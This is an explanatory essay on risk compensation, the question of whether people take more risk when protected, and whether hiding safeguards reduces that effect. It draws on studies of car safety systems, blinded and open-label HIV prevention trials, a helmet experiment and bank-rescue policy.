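Electronic stability control comes closest to filling the empty cell in the table. It senses when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring the car back under control. Because it prevents crashes, one would expect some drivers to compensate for it. But it does nothing in most ordinary driving, and many owners don't know they have it.

Two telephone surveys in Canada measured how many drivers knew about electronic stability control. One reached 500 randomly selected drivers, and the other reached 1,017 owners of 2006 to 2008 cars equipped with it. Among these owners, 63 percent knew their car had the system and 23 percent had never heard of it. Of those who knew, 90 percent believed it had made driving safer and said they were confident it would work in an emergency, while 23 percent reported lasting changes in their driving since they had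 started using the car. The owners who reported changes make up about one in seven of all the owners surveyed, assuming nobody else's driving changed.

There is little reason to assume that, and the lack of a comparison group is the main weakness of the result. A new car usually differs from the old one in its engine, tyres and noise, and any of these could change how someone drives. To estimate the effect of knowing about stability control, a study would have to compare the 63 percent with the figure for owners of the same models who didn't know about it, preferably using something better than their own reports. Drivers may not notice that they have gradually started taking bends faster, or may not want to admit it. The figure also counts changes of any kind, so it may include drivers who became more careful.

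Even such a comparison would have a problem, because drivers choose whether to learn about their cars. Enthusiasts are more likely to know what stability control is, and they may drive faster anyway.

The researchers thought that some drivers were likely to adapt to the system, but that its proven effectiveness probably outweighed any increase in unsafe driving. They encouraged carmakers to market it realistically and asked driver-training organisations to provide balanced information. If the danger is that people expect too much from a device, telling them its limits is a direct remedy, including for the majority who already know they have it.

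If drivers offset much of the benefit of stability control, the effect might be visible in national death rates. Earlier studies estimated that the system reduced fatal single-vehicle and rollover crashes by around 50 percent. af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023), in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, compared those estimates with American data for 1991 to 2021. They calculated how much fatal crashes should have fallen as more cars acquired the system, and found that the actual decline was much smaller. The effect on rollovers was at most two thirds of earlier estimates. They detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and the result for all fatal crashes depended on the method of analysis.

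The earlier estimates came from comparing real cars with and without the system, so they already included at least some of the change in how people drove. Neither set of figures measures Evans's expected effect, which is what would happen if nobody changed their driving, so the difference between them can't be read as an offset of one third for rollovers. af Wåhlberg and Dorn mainly blame errors of method in the earlier studies, but they also list behavioural adaptation and safer drivers buying the system first as reasons why those estimates might have been too high. Their own approach also has a weakness, because many other things affect national crash trends over thirty years. The benefit of stability control is probably less certain than people used to think, and its offset remains unknown.

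### Learning by experience

Hiding a device that prevents crashes will not achieve much if drivers notice its effects themselves, and there is good evidence that they can judge a car's basic performance this way. Brakes and tyres wear out without any announcement, but Evans found signs that drivers of older cars allow for the wear. In an observational study at two junctions, drivers of newer cars braked harder when they stopped and were more likely to enter the junction after the light had turned red. Among cars involved in crashes, a seven-year-old car was about 30 percent less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. Older cars may have more cautious owners, but the results are consistent with drivers learning from the feel of the pedal how well their cars can stop.

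An experiment at Renault came closer to isolating the role of feel. In *Do sport modes cause behavioral adaptation?*, Melman, Tapus and colleagues (2022) had 31 employees drive a test track five times with different settings, without telling them which was active. The dashboard looked the same throughout. One setting made the accelerator more sensitive and kept the car in a lower gear for longer, without changing the maximum power. Another only made the engine sound louder.

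| Measure | Normal setting | More responsive accelerator | Louder engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the first 5 seconds (m/s²) | 1.92 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| Time above the 110 km/h limit | 5.9% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Speed in bends (km/h) | 48.5 | 48.4 | 48.1 |

With the more responsive accelerator, drivers pressed the pedal less deeply but still pulled away about 15 percent faster. They rated the car as sportier and no less dangerous. Melman and colleagues concluded that drivers pulled away faster because accelerating was easier, not because the car felt sportier or because their sense of danger had changed.

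A sport mode is not a safeguard, and most of the drivers were engineers and technicians who knew that each run involved a different set of systems, so they may have paid closer attention to the car than ordinary drivers would. But the study shows how quickly people can respond to something nobody has described to them. It also supports the earlier objection that people can respond to a car's performance without feeling safer, in which case keeping quiet about the safety benefit would not prevent the response.

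Modern driver assistance raises the same problem on a larger scale. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of systems that control both steering and speed while the driver keeps watch. Drivers generally trusted a system more as they became familiar with it. Many overestimated what it could do in bad weather or complicated traffic, and those who trusted it too much paid less attention to the road. Most of the existing research does not show how habits develop, so the review recommends long-term studies of drivers.

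*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports interviews with 60 Australian drivers, several of whom had gradually come to feel that their driver-assistance systems would deal with danger. Others had become so used to reversing cameras or parking alarms that they struggled in cars without them. These habits can outlast the system. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they went back to steering themselves.

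Not every study finds such changes. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios mention one in which drivers kept the same speeds and following distances when they used adaptive cruise control. Experience also sometimes corrects people's beliefs. In a recent road test of more advanced automation, drivers understood the system more accurately and felt safer with repeated use, but their overall trust did not increase.

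The response may also be concentrated in a minority of drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 with records for 2.6 million cars. Car models with systems that warn drivers about drifting out of the lane, getting too close to the car ahead, or a nearby pedestrian had roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, after adjustment for the number of cars, distance driven and type of car. But once the researchers accounted for each model's parking tickets, the association held only for models whose drivers were prone to violations. The data describe models, not individual drivers, so the association may also reflect a preference for well-equipped cars among people who like to speed.

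These studies show that experience with a system changes drivers' behaviour, but most of the drivers knew they had the system. They don't show that the same would happen with drivers who have never heard of it, although this seems likely where the system beeps, steers or brakes in everyday traffic. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios note that many drivers don't know everything their car can do, and some don't realise it has such systems. Such a driver could still learn that the car tends to stay in its lane. Drivers have far fewer chances to learn about stability control. Someone who never comes close to skidding may never feel it, and someone who does come close may think the road was less slippery than it looked.

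### The missing evidence on invisible changes

Evans's failure to find any response to an invisible change is not strong evidence, because few researchers had a reason to look for one. Studies of risk compensation usually start with a device that drivers can notice, since a response to it seems likely. Evans did not measure how drivers responded to door beams. He reasoned that any reaction to national fatality figures or news reports could hardly be more than microscopic.

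How much a null result should change one's mind depends on how likely researchers were to detect a response if there was one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that drivers respond to an invisible change. If researchers had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real response, finding nothing should lower that probability to about 9 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, it should fall only to about 44 percent. These figures are invented, but the road evidence is probably closer to the second case, because serious crashes are so rare that even a fairly large study could miss a small change in driving.

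The reasoning can also become circular. If researchers found that drivers took bends faster in cars with stability control, they would probably conclude that the drivers had felt it working, and would no longer call it invisible. The rule that people never respond to invisible changes would then be almost true by definition, and would do little to help predict whether drivers will notice a particular device.

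The better argument for expecting no response to door beams is that drivers have no plausible way to learn about the added protection. The car feels no different, and crashes are too rare for anyone to learn from them. This argument is weaker for stability control, which prevents the frightening skids that, on Summala's account, would otherwise keep drivers' speed in check. Evans limited his claim about door beams to the short term, but if drivers do speed up in the absence of skids, the change could take years of uneventful driving to develop.

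## Trials in which people did not know they were protected

The Munich trial had no group of taxi drivers who unknowingly had anti-lock brakes. A blinded medical trial has something close to such a group, because some participants get a drug or vaccine, the rest get an inactive placebo, and nobody tells them which. In an open-label trial, participants know what they are getting. If people take more risk only when they believe they are protected, an offset should appear in open-label trials and largely disappear in blinded ones.

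Most of the relevant trials are about preventing HIV. Researchers have long worried that people who feel protected against it will take more risk, by using condoms less often or having more partners.

### Separating protection from belief

Vaccination normally combines two things, the vaccine itself and the message that one has had it. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023), in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, separate them. Write Y(*a*, *m*) for the infection rate among people who get treatment *a* (1 for the vaccine, 0 for a placebo) and message *m* (1 for "you had the vaccine", 0 for "you had the placebo"). Then:

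- Y(1, *m*) versus Y(0, *m*) gives the effect of the vaccine alone.
- Y(*a*, 1) versus Y(*a*, 0) gives the effect of the message alone.
- Y(1, 1) versus Y(0, 0) gives the effect of both together.

Suppose a vaccine halves the risk from each exposure, and people who think they have had it expose themselves 20 percent more often. With invented numbers, infections per thousand people might look like this:

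| | Told they had the placebo | Told they had the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| **Had the placebo** | 10 | 12 |
| **Had the vaccine** | 5 | 6 |

In an open-label trial, there are 10 infections in the unvaccinated group and 6 in the vaccinated group. The vaccine should have prevented 5 infections but prevented only 4, so Evans's *f* is −0.2. If the vaccinated people did not know they had been vaccinated, they would have 5 infections instead of 6.

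A trial with all four groups would measure this directly. Researchers have run such trials with alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and treatments for nausea, but Stensrud and colleagues knew of none with a vaccine. A vaccine trial of this kind would mean lying to people about whether they were protected from a disease, and some might catch the disease as a result.

An ordinary blinded trial has only two groups, and participants don't know which one they are in. Comparing the groups shows how well the vaccine works when behaviour is the same. It can't reveal risk compensation, because if participants take more risk on the chance that they are protected, they will do so in both groups. Dunn and Glidden (2015) say in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* that people often miss this.

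Researchers can learn more by asking participants which treatment they think they received. Two people who both received the placebo are equally unprotected, so if the one who thinks they got the vaccine takes more risks, that belief may be the reason. But the comparison is reliable only if nothing else influences both belief and infection. A side effect such as a sore arm can reveal to participants that they got the vaccine, and people who already take more risks may be more likely to believe they got it.

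Blinded trials test the argument for hiding safeguards more directly than accident statistics do. Accident statistics rarely record what drivers believed about their cars, and drivers often choose their own safety equipment. In a blinded trial, researchers assign the protection at random and can ask participants whether they think they are protected before counting infections. The main difference from a truly hidden safeguard is that participants know they may be protected.

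### The blinded iPrEx trial

The iPrEx trial tested pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people take HIV drugs before exposure to prevent infection. It enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women at 11 sites in six countries between 2007 and 2009, and randomly assigned them to a daily pill containing two HIV drugs or to a placebo. The pill reduced new infections by 44 percent overall and by 92 percent among participants with detectable levels of the drugs.

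*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) reports that after 12 weeks, 553 participants thought they were taking the drug, 223 thought they were taking the placebo, and 1,429 said they didn't know. These beliefs were evenly spread between the two arms, so the blinding seems to have worked.

As far as the researchers could tell, believing they had the drug did not lead participants to take more risk. Whether participants believed they had the drug or the placebo, their number of receptive anal sex partners fell and their condom use rose. Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who believed they had the placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.6 to 1.4, so a substantial increase is still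 possible. Participants who believed they had the drug also did not become more careful than the others when they stopped taking the pills.

People don't always tell interviewers the truth about sex, so the researchers also looked at infections. New cases of syphilis became less common during the trial, and their rate did not differ by which treatment participants believed they were getting. The placebo arm is an especially clean test because participants who believed they had the drug felt protected but weren't. If feeling protected had led them to take more risks, they should have caught HIV more often than those who correctly guessed that they had the placebo. Their rate was 0.8 times as high, though the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 1.8.

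The analysis also shows how easily a researcher could find risk compensation where there was none. In the three months before the trial, participants who later believed they had the drug had averaged 12.8 receptive partners, compared with 7.7 for those who later believed they had the placebo. Without these earlier figures, a researcher might have concluded that the belief caused the difference. Marcus and colleagues suggest instead that people with more partners reassured themselves by deciding they had the drug.

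Dunn and Glidden (Glidden had worked on the iPrEx analysis) list several weaknesses, including the wide intervals and the many participants who wouldn't guess whether they were taking the drug. The most important is that nobody yet knew how well the drug worked. Only a third of the participants who thought they were taking it rated it as highly effective. iPrEx therefore provides little evidence about people who are confident that they are protected.

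### Vaccine trials

A much larger trial of an HIV vaccine produced a similar result. Ackers, Greenberg and colleagues (2012), in *High and Persistent HIV Seroincidence in Men Who Have Sex with Men*, followed 4,684 American men, two thirds of them assigned to the vaccine, for up to three years. The vaccine didn't work, so no real protection could mask the effect of extra risk taking. During the trial 338 men caught HIV. Neither the treatment participants believed they had received (p = 0.62) nor how effective they thought the vaccine was (p = 0.47) predicted infection. But the p-values don't show how large a difference the data could rule out, and the men received HIV counselling every six months.

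Blinding can also keep researchers from mistaking a biological effect for risk compensation. In the blinded STEP trial of another HIV vaccine, some vaccinated men had a higher risk of infection than men given the placebo. Fred Hutch's *STEP analysis confirms higher HIV risk in some vaccine participants* (2012) reports that risky behaviour did not differ significantly between the arms, and Ann Duerr, who led the analysis, thought the cause was biological.

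People who feel safer do not always take more risks. *Exploring evidence for behavioral risk compensation among participants* (2017) describes a vaccine trial in which participants came to worry less about HIV and to think they were less likely to catch it. Over the same period, they reported less unprotected sex with casual partners. They may have felt safer because they had become more careful.

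A blinded trial will miss risk compensation if participants think that merely joining it protects them. *If It's Not Working, Why Would They Be Testing It?* reports that this belief was common among people interviewed in India. Some overestimated the vaccine or did not understand what a placebo was, and others mistook the trial for a prevention programme. Participants who think this way could take more risk in both arms, whichever treatment they believe they have.

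The closest thing to a direct test comes when researchers tell participants what they received, which changes what participants know but not how well they are protected. In *Sexual Behaviours and Practices before and after Phase I/II HIV Vaccine Trial*, people interviewed in Dar es Salaam said that some volunteers had protected themselves during the trial, then started having several partners once they learned that they had been vaccinated. This is what we would expect if hiding a safeguard reduces risk compensation, but the accounts are largely second-hand and don't show how common such behaviour was.

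### The open-label PROUD trial

PROUD tested the same drugs as iPrEx, but its participants knew they were taking them. For *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) recruited 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics in England. All had recently had anal sex without a condom. The researchers randomly assigned them to start PrEP immediately or after a year. The iPrEx results were public by then, so men could also know that the drugs worked.

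| | iPrEx | PROUD |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know what they are taking | No | Yes |
| Comparison group | Placebo | Wait for one year |
| Participants | 2,499 in six countries | 544 in England |
| Counselling | Monthly | Each clinic's usual practice |
| Reduction in HIV infections | 44% | 86% |

Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that had to wait. One of the three had probably caught it before he started the pills, and the other two had not collected any for months.

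The drugs were more effective in PROUD than in iPrEx, whereas a large offset should have made them less effective. If one puts 44 percent into Evans's equation as the expected effect and 86 percent as the actual effect, *f* is about 0.95. This is more likely to be because the men took their pills than because they became far more careful. Blood tests found the drug in all 52 men who were tested and said they were taking PrEP. McCormack and colleagues point out that participants have less reason to take a tablet every day if it might be a placebo. Like a seat belt, PrEP works only if people use it, so secrecy could do more harm by causing missed pills than good by reducing risk compensation.

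Men in the immediate group showed some sign of taking more risk. After a year, 21 percent of them reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12 percent of those still waiting (p = 0.03). The total number of partners did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 406 men returned the one-year questionnaire, and so few kept up their sexual diaries that the researchers could not follow individual behaviour over time.

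Infections other than HIV provide a more objective measure, because PrEP doesn't prevent them. Clinics diagnosed at least one bacterial infection in 57 percent of the immediate group and 50 percent of the other group. But men on PrEP visited more often to collect prescriptions, so they had more tests. After adjustment for the number of tests, the odds of rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia were the same in both groups, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 28 percent lower to 38 percent higher. Dunn and Glidden considered PROUD the most robust evidence on risk compensation from PrEP at the time, though Dunn had helped to run it.

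Even a real increase in risk taking might have offset little of the protection against HIV. Suppose people on PrEP expose themselves 25 percent more often, and their risk rises in proportion. If the drug prevents 90 percent of infections at a given level of exposure, their risk rises from 10 percent of its original level to 12.5 percent, which offsets about 3 percent of the protection. If the drug prevents only 44 percent, their risk rises from 56 percent to 70 percent, which offsets about 32 percent of the protection. The same change in behaviour therefore offsets a larger share of the protection when the safeguard is weak, so keeping a weak safeguard secret could preserve more of its benefit. PrEP does not prevent gonorrhoea, so the extra exposure raises the risk of that infection by 25 percent.

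In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) looked for risk compensation among sex workers in Dakar, who have a financial reason to take risks because they can charge more for sex without a condom. They randomly assigned 500 women to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Three to eight months later, women in the immediate group were 34.5 percentage points more likely to be using PrEP and 11 points more likely to report using a condom with all of their last three clients. But the analysis included only 308 women, and those on PrEP may have overstated their condom use.

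People may expect to compensate more than they do. *Preparing for the Rollout of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* describes a survey in which women in Kenya and South Africa were asked to imagine sexual situations with and without PrEP. Depending on the situation, 27 to 40 percent said they would be more likely to take a risk if they were using it. The women were stating intentions, but neither PROUD nor the Dakar trial found a general increase in risky behaviour among people who had the drug.

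### The effect of counselling

HIV trials are poorly suited to observing how people behave when left alone. As *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women* explains, researchers have an ethical duty to offer participants free condoms, treatment for sexually transmitted infections and advice on reducing risk. These services could easily lead to safer behaviour in people who would otherwise have taken more risks.

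Counselling can hide a real difference between two belief groups, though it doesn't create a false one if both receive the same amount. It also makes the general fall in risky behaviour during iPrEx hard to interpret. Some of that fall may have been regression to the mean, as people who joined during an unusually risky period went back to their normal habits. A comparison group outside the trial would help separate these explanations, but most HIV prevention trials don't have one.

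Marcus and colleagues reply that counselling and testing will accompany PrEP in ordinary use too. This is a good answer when deciding whether to offer PrEP, but not when predicting how people will respond to a car safety system or another product that comes without monthly advice.

### Whether "risk compensation" is the right frame

Some researchers think risk compensation is the wrong question to ask about PrEP. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) note that people raised the same worry about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment, needle exchanges and the HPV vaccine. They think the worry stems from moral judgements about sex, and argue that it has become a reason to withhold protection from people who need it.

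They also object that many studies treat any change in sexual behaviour as risk compensation. Someone who stops using condoms after starting PrEP may still be much less likely to catch HIV than before. *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial design* adds that PROUD's participants judged risk by several things besides condoms, including whether they were taking PrEP and whether a partner's treatment had suppressed the virus. Counting sex without a condom as "unprotected" leaves out these other factors.

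The objection is right that a change in behaviour does not by itself establish an offset, but it doesn't show that people fail to respond to feeling safer. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite interviews with 41 PROUD participants, about half of whom said they had taken more risks. They also count less fear and a better sex life among the benefits of PrEP, and a measure based only on infections leaves these out. On their view, hiding a safeguard to prevent risk compensation could deprive people of some of its benefits.

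### The helmet presented as an eye-tracker mount

The trials so far test whether believing they are protected makes people take more risk. In the helmet experiment described earlier, people seemed to take more risk even without that belief. Gamble and Walker randomly assigned 80 adults aged 17 to 56 to wear a supposed eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet (39 people) or a baseball cap (41 people). The eye tracking and its calibration were both fake.

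Participants then played a computer game with 30 balloons. Each press of a button inflated the balloon and added to a sum of imaginary money, which they lost if the balloon burst. They could stop and bank the money at any time. The risk score was the average number of presses on balloons that didn't burst. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about sensation seeking, which includes a taste for thrills and a tendency to get bored.

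| Measure | Helmet | Cap | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon presses | 40.4 | 31.1 | 0.59 |
| Sensation seeking | 23.2 | 18.8 | 0.73 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Anxiety did not differ, so the helmet doesn't seem to have had its effect by calming people. The result also did not depend on how often participants cycled or wore a helmet.

These effects are fairly large for such a small change, and the small sample is a reason for caution. The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.63. Significant results from studies of this size tend to overstate the true effect, because smaller estimates often fail to reach significance. The participants also knew that the researchers were measuring risk taking, and a bicycle helmet is easy to recognise, so some may have consciously thought about safety whatever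 the experimenter called the helmet.

The balloon game is also an odd measure of danger. Balloons burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. If every point was equally likely, a player would earn the most on average by stopping at 64. Both groups stopped well short of that, so the helmet group's extra risk was probably profitable, unlike the risk of driving too fast on ice.

An earlier experiment on real bicycles points to a more limited effect. According to Gamble and Walker, Fyhri and Phillips had people ride downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet did not speed up when they put one on. Gamble and Walker suggest that the procedures may explain the difference, since the cyclists knew they were riding both with and without a helmet and had an obvious physical reason to think about it. Rojas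 Castro and colleagues go further and say that the literature shows no increase in risk taking from helmets.

If the finding holds up, it refutes the claim that people take more risk only when they know they are protected. It would be far more surprising if people also responded to protection they can't notice, which one could test by hiding the padding inside an ordinary-looking cap and comparing it with an unpadded cap of the same weight and feel.

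### Belief over the long run

None of these trials randomly assigned participants' beliefs about whether they were protected while keeping the protection itself the same. iPrEx participants formed their own beliefs, and PROUD participants who received the drug knew they were getting it. The results fit the idea that people compensate only when they feel protected, but they would look much the same if people hardly compensated for PrEP at all.

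Circumcision offers a way to separate the effect of being protected from the effect of believing it. It partly protects men against HIV, and a man knows whether he has had it. *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* compared 620 men randomly assigned to circumcision with 689 uncircumcised men and found no association between circumcision and risk compensation. But many men elsewhere were circumcised long before anyone told them that it reduced the risk. Telling them changes their belief without changing their protection. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV*, a study in Cape Town, proposes randomising who receives this information. Researchers could do so without lying to anyone, although they would have to justify making some people wait for it.

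Such an experiment would need to run for years. Toh and colleagues note that risk compensation seems more evident in recent PrEP studies, as one would expect if people became more confident in the drug as evidence accumulated. The change may also spread to people who aren't taking it. Rojas Castro and colleagues describe a worry that people not on PrEP could become less careful because HIV seems easier to avoid, even though they still benefit from other people's protection. A trial that follows only its own participants would miss this. Experience can also make people more careful, as some PrEP users said that the prospect of another infection reminded them of the drug's limits.

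Long-term changes in behaviour are harder to study when a safeguard proves effective. In October 2014, PROUD's steering committee saw how many more men in the waiting group were catching HIV and recommended offering PrEP to everyone in that group. After that, the researchers had no unprotected group whose behaviour they could compare with that of the men who had started PrEP at once.

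## What people assume when protection is not announced

People can form beliefs about protection without any announcement, as some participants in the iPrEx trial did about their pills. They may guess from a company's reputation or from what the authorities did last time, and some learn from experience, as drivers do. They may also overestimate how much protection they have.

The case for hiding safeguards depends on the idea that a hidden safeguard doesn't change how safe people feel. Even if that is true, it could be a poor reason for secrecy, because people who already overestimate their protection could become more careful if told the truth.

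### When disclosure beats silence

Suppose an activity carries a risk of 100 units, and a new safeguard cuts the risk from each exposure by 20 percent. Suppose also that people increase their exposure by half the percentage reduction they believe in, so someone who believes the safeguard cuts risk by 20 percent does 10 percent more of the activity. The last column gives Evans's *f*, measured from the original risk of 100.

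| What people believe | Change in exposure | Resulting risk | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no safeguard | None | 80 | 0 |
| It cuts risk by 20%, as accurately announced | 10% more | 80 × 1.10 = 88 | −0.4 |
| It cuts risk by 50%, though nobody has said so | 25% more | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | −1 |

If nobody suspects the safeguard, secrecy is better than disclosure by 8 points. If people assume it halves their risk, their extra exposure cancels the whole benefit, and an accurate announcement would reduce the risk by 12 points.

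The numbers are invented, but the condition behind them is general. Let *R* be the original risk, *p* the true reduction, *b* the reduction people believe in on average, and *k* the strength of their response (one half in the example). Then:

risk = *R* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *kb*)

An announcement changes only *b*. If people believe the reduction is *s* when they hear nothing and *d* after the announcement, disclosure gives the lower risk when 1 + *kd* is less than 1 + *ks*. For any positive *k*, this requires *d* to be less than *s*. If the announcement is accurate and people believe it, *d* equals *p*, so disclosure gives lower risk than silence whenever people would otherwise overestimate the protection.

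The comparison depends on the average belief, so a few people who overestimate the protection are not enough to make disclosure the better policy. If some people believe in a 50 percent reduction and the rest in none, silence and disclosure lead to equal risk when 40 percent of people hold the inflated belief. If only a quarter do, the risk under silence is 85, and silence remains the better policy. Disclosure can be better with a smaller share if the people who assume the most protection also respond to it most strongly.

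The announcement also has to be accurate. If advertising persuaded everyone that the safeguard cut risk by 60 percent, risk would rise to 104, which is higher than it would be with no safeguard.

People may have held the inflated belief before the safeguard existed. In that case the original risk was 125, because they were exposing themselves 25 percent more often in the belief that they had protection they lacked. Adding the safeguard quietly cuts the risk by the full 20 percent, to 100, because nobody compensates for it. A researcher comparing behaviour before and after would correctly conclude that the hidden safeguard had caused no risk compensation. Announcing it accurately would still have reduced the risk further, to 88.

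### Moral hazard and bank rescues

Governments and central banks often rescue failing banks, and many have refused to say in advance when they would do so. Economists have studied how banks respond, partly because they worry about moral hazard, an insurance industry term for the way insurance can make people less careful. A bank that makes a risky loan keeps the profit if the borrower repays, but if the loan causes the bank to fail, whoever pays for the rescue bears part of the loss.

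Moral hazard and risk compensation both depend on how much protection people think they have, but they differ slightly. Better brakes make a crash less likely, whereas a rescue mainly changes who pays for a failure.

The beliefs of a bank's creditors matter, as do those of its managers. As Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) explain in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, depositors with money at risk demand higher interest from a riskier bank or withdraw their money, which gives managers a reason to be careful. Depositors who expect to get everything back have little reason to check how risky the bank is. Deposit insurance pays whatever caused the bank to fail, whereas life insurers often refuse to pay out for suicide so that the policy doesn't encourage it.

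A guarantee of bank deposits is explicit if a published scheme sets out who is entitled to how much, and implicit if people only expect the government to step in. About 20 countries had explicit deposit insurance in 1980, and more than 100 had it by 2016. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt assume that every other country has implicit insurance.

Deposit insurance is meant largely to prevent bank runs, which it can't do if it is secret. Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If depositors expect a rush of withdrawals, each has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound before the rush. Insurance removes that reason only for depositors who know about it and trust it. In the standard model of bank runs, by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, the insurer never has to pay if depositors fully trust the insurance, because nobody runs.

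### Constructive ambiguity

Authorities can be vaguer about rescuing a whole bank. Under a policy of constructive ambiguity, they do not announce which banks they would rescue or in what circumstances, hoping that bankers who can't count on help will take less risk. The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in 1873 that a central bank should instead state publicly how it would act as an emergency lender.

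Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, finds a flaw in the usual defence of ambiguity about bail-outs. Central bankers argue that banks would exploit an announced policy, which implies that banks can't work out an unannounced one. That conflicts with rational expectations, the standard assumption in economics that people use what they know and don't keep making the same mistake.

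Freixas justifies ambiguity differently, by comparing the cost of rescuing a bank with the cost of closing it. If the central bank can't commit itself in advance, it waits for a bank to fail and then takes the cheaper option. Bankers can make the same comparison, so they arrange their borrowing to get as much as possible out of a rescue. If the central bank can commit itself, its best policy is often to rescue only some of the banks that qualify, as if by lottery. A bank qualifies based on how much uninsured debt it has. The best policy is always to rescue a bank that is "too big to fail", meaning that its failure would do too much damage.

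This version of ambiguity would still discourage risk taking if the central bank announced the odds of the lottery, because the policy works by providing less protection. Bankers would know the odds but not whether their own bank would win, much as American car thieves could know that LoJack was common without knowing which cars had it.

Other models reach similar conclusions. Freixas describes one by Charles Goodhart and Haizhou Huang (1998), which shows why a central bank might rescue only banks above a certain size, and why it might consider ambiguity once it takes the future into account. In a model by Eijffinger and Nijskens, a promise never to rescue a bank is not credible because keeping it would cost too much, while certain rescue causes moral hazard. Committing to decide on rescue by lottery can lead the bank to hold capital and readily available money beyond what the rules require,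 unless these are too expensive.

A policy of rescuing banks by lottery is hard to keep to. When a large bank is about to collapse, the authorities have strong reasons to rescue it whatever the lottery's result, and bankers know this. The record also suggests that the authorities usually rescue failing banks. Freixas cites a study by Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, in which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. A banker who knew only these figures could put the chance of a rescue at about 70 percent, however little the central bank said about its policy.

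Bankers can learn to expect a rescue from only a few cases. A banker who starts by treating every possible probability of rescue as equally likely, then sees *n* failing banks rescued in a row, would estimate the chance that the next one will be rescued at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 67 percent after one rescue and 80 percent after three. The authorities can lower that estimate by letting a bank fail, but then they have to accept the damage they were trying to avoid.

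Vinogradov (2010) argues that uncertainty about how the authorities will respond to bank failures can itself be destructive. Bank runs suggest one reason, since creditors who are unsure of a rescue have more cause to withdraw their money early.

### Explicit insurance and banking crises

If people overestimate an implicit guarantee, replacing it with a limited explicit one should reduce risk taking. The two best-known studies of this prediction had opposite results.

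Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable. The journal version appeared in 2002. They counted a country as having a crisis if at least one of these was true:

- Bad loans and other non-performing assets exceeded 10 percent of the banking system's assets.
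- Rescuing the banks cost at least 2 percent of national income.
- The government nationalised banks on a large scale.
- There were extensive bank runs, or the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits.

They then used a logit model, which estimates how each factor, such as economic growth, inflation or interest rates, changes the odds of a crisis while holding the others constant. They usually left out the years after a crisis began, because a crisis can change these conditions.

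Governments often introduce deposit insurance because their banks are in trouble, which could make the insurance look like a cause of crises. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to correct for this by using adoption in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would adopt insurance. This helps if the neighbours' decisions affect a country's banks only through its own decision to adopt, which is debatable because financial trouble also spreads across borders.

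A country that insured deposits up to four times its income per person was an estimated five times more likely to have a banking crisis than one with a limit below its income per person. Deposit insurance also raised the risk more where the government ran the scheme and where legal and political institutions were weak.

The simple comparison between countries with and without explicit insurance is less convincing. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) report in *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe* that the difference was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Barry Eichengreen and Carlos Arteta found that the result did not hold when they looked only at developing countries and ignored differences in the design of the schemes. But in *Cross-Country Empirical Studies of Systemic Bank Distress*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2005) extended their earlier work on the causes of crises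 to 2002, which increased the number of crises from 31 to 77. Explicit insurance still appeared to be a risk factor.

### Explicit insurance in Europe

Gropp and Vesala (2004), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, found that explicit insurance may have reduced risk taking. They used 896 yearly observations of 128 banks in the European Union from 1992 to 1998. A 1994 directive required every member state to insure deposits up to at least 20,000 euros. Greece, Portugal, Sweden and Finland had no explicit scheme at the time. They introduced one at different dates, and Finland did so only after the study period.

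The researchers measured risk in three ways. Problem loans and share-price volatility not explained by market-wide movements were lower with explicit insurance. Leverage, a bank's debt relative to its value, was higher. Banks also financed themselves with more insured deposits, which let them avoid some scrutiny from uninsured creditors.

The reduction in risk was concentrated in certain banks:

| Type of bank | Share-price volatility with explicit insurance |
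|---|---|
| More subordinated debt than the median bank | 20% lower |
| Little to lose by going out of business | 25% lower |
| Not "too big to fail" | 25% lower |
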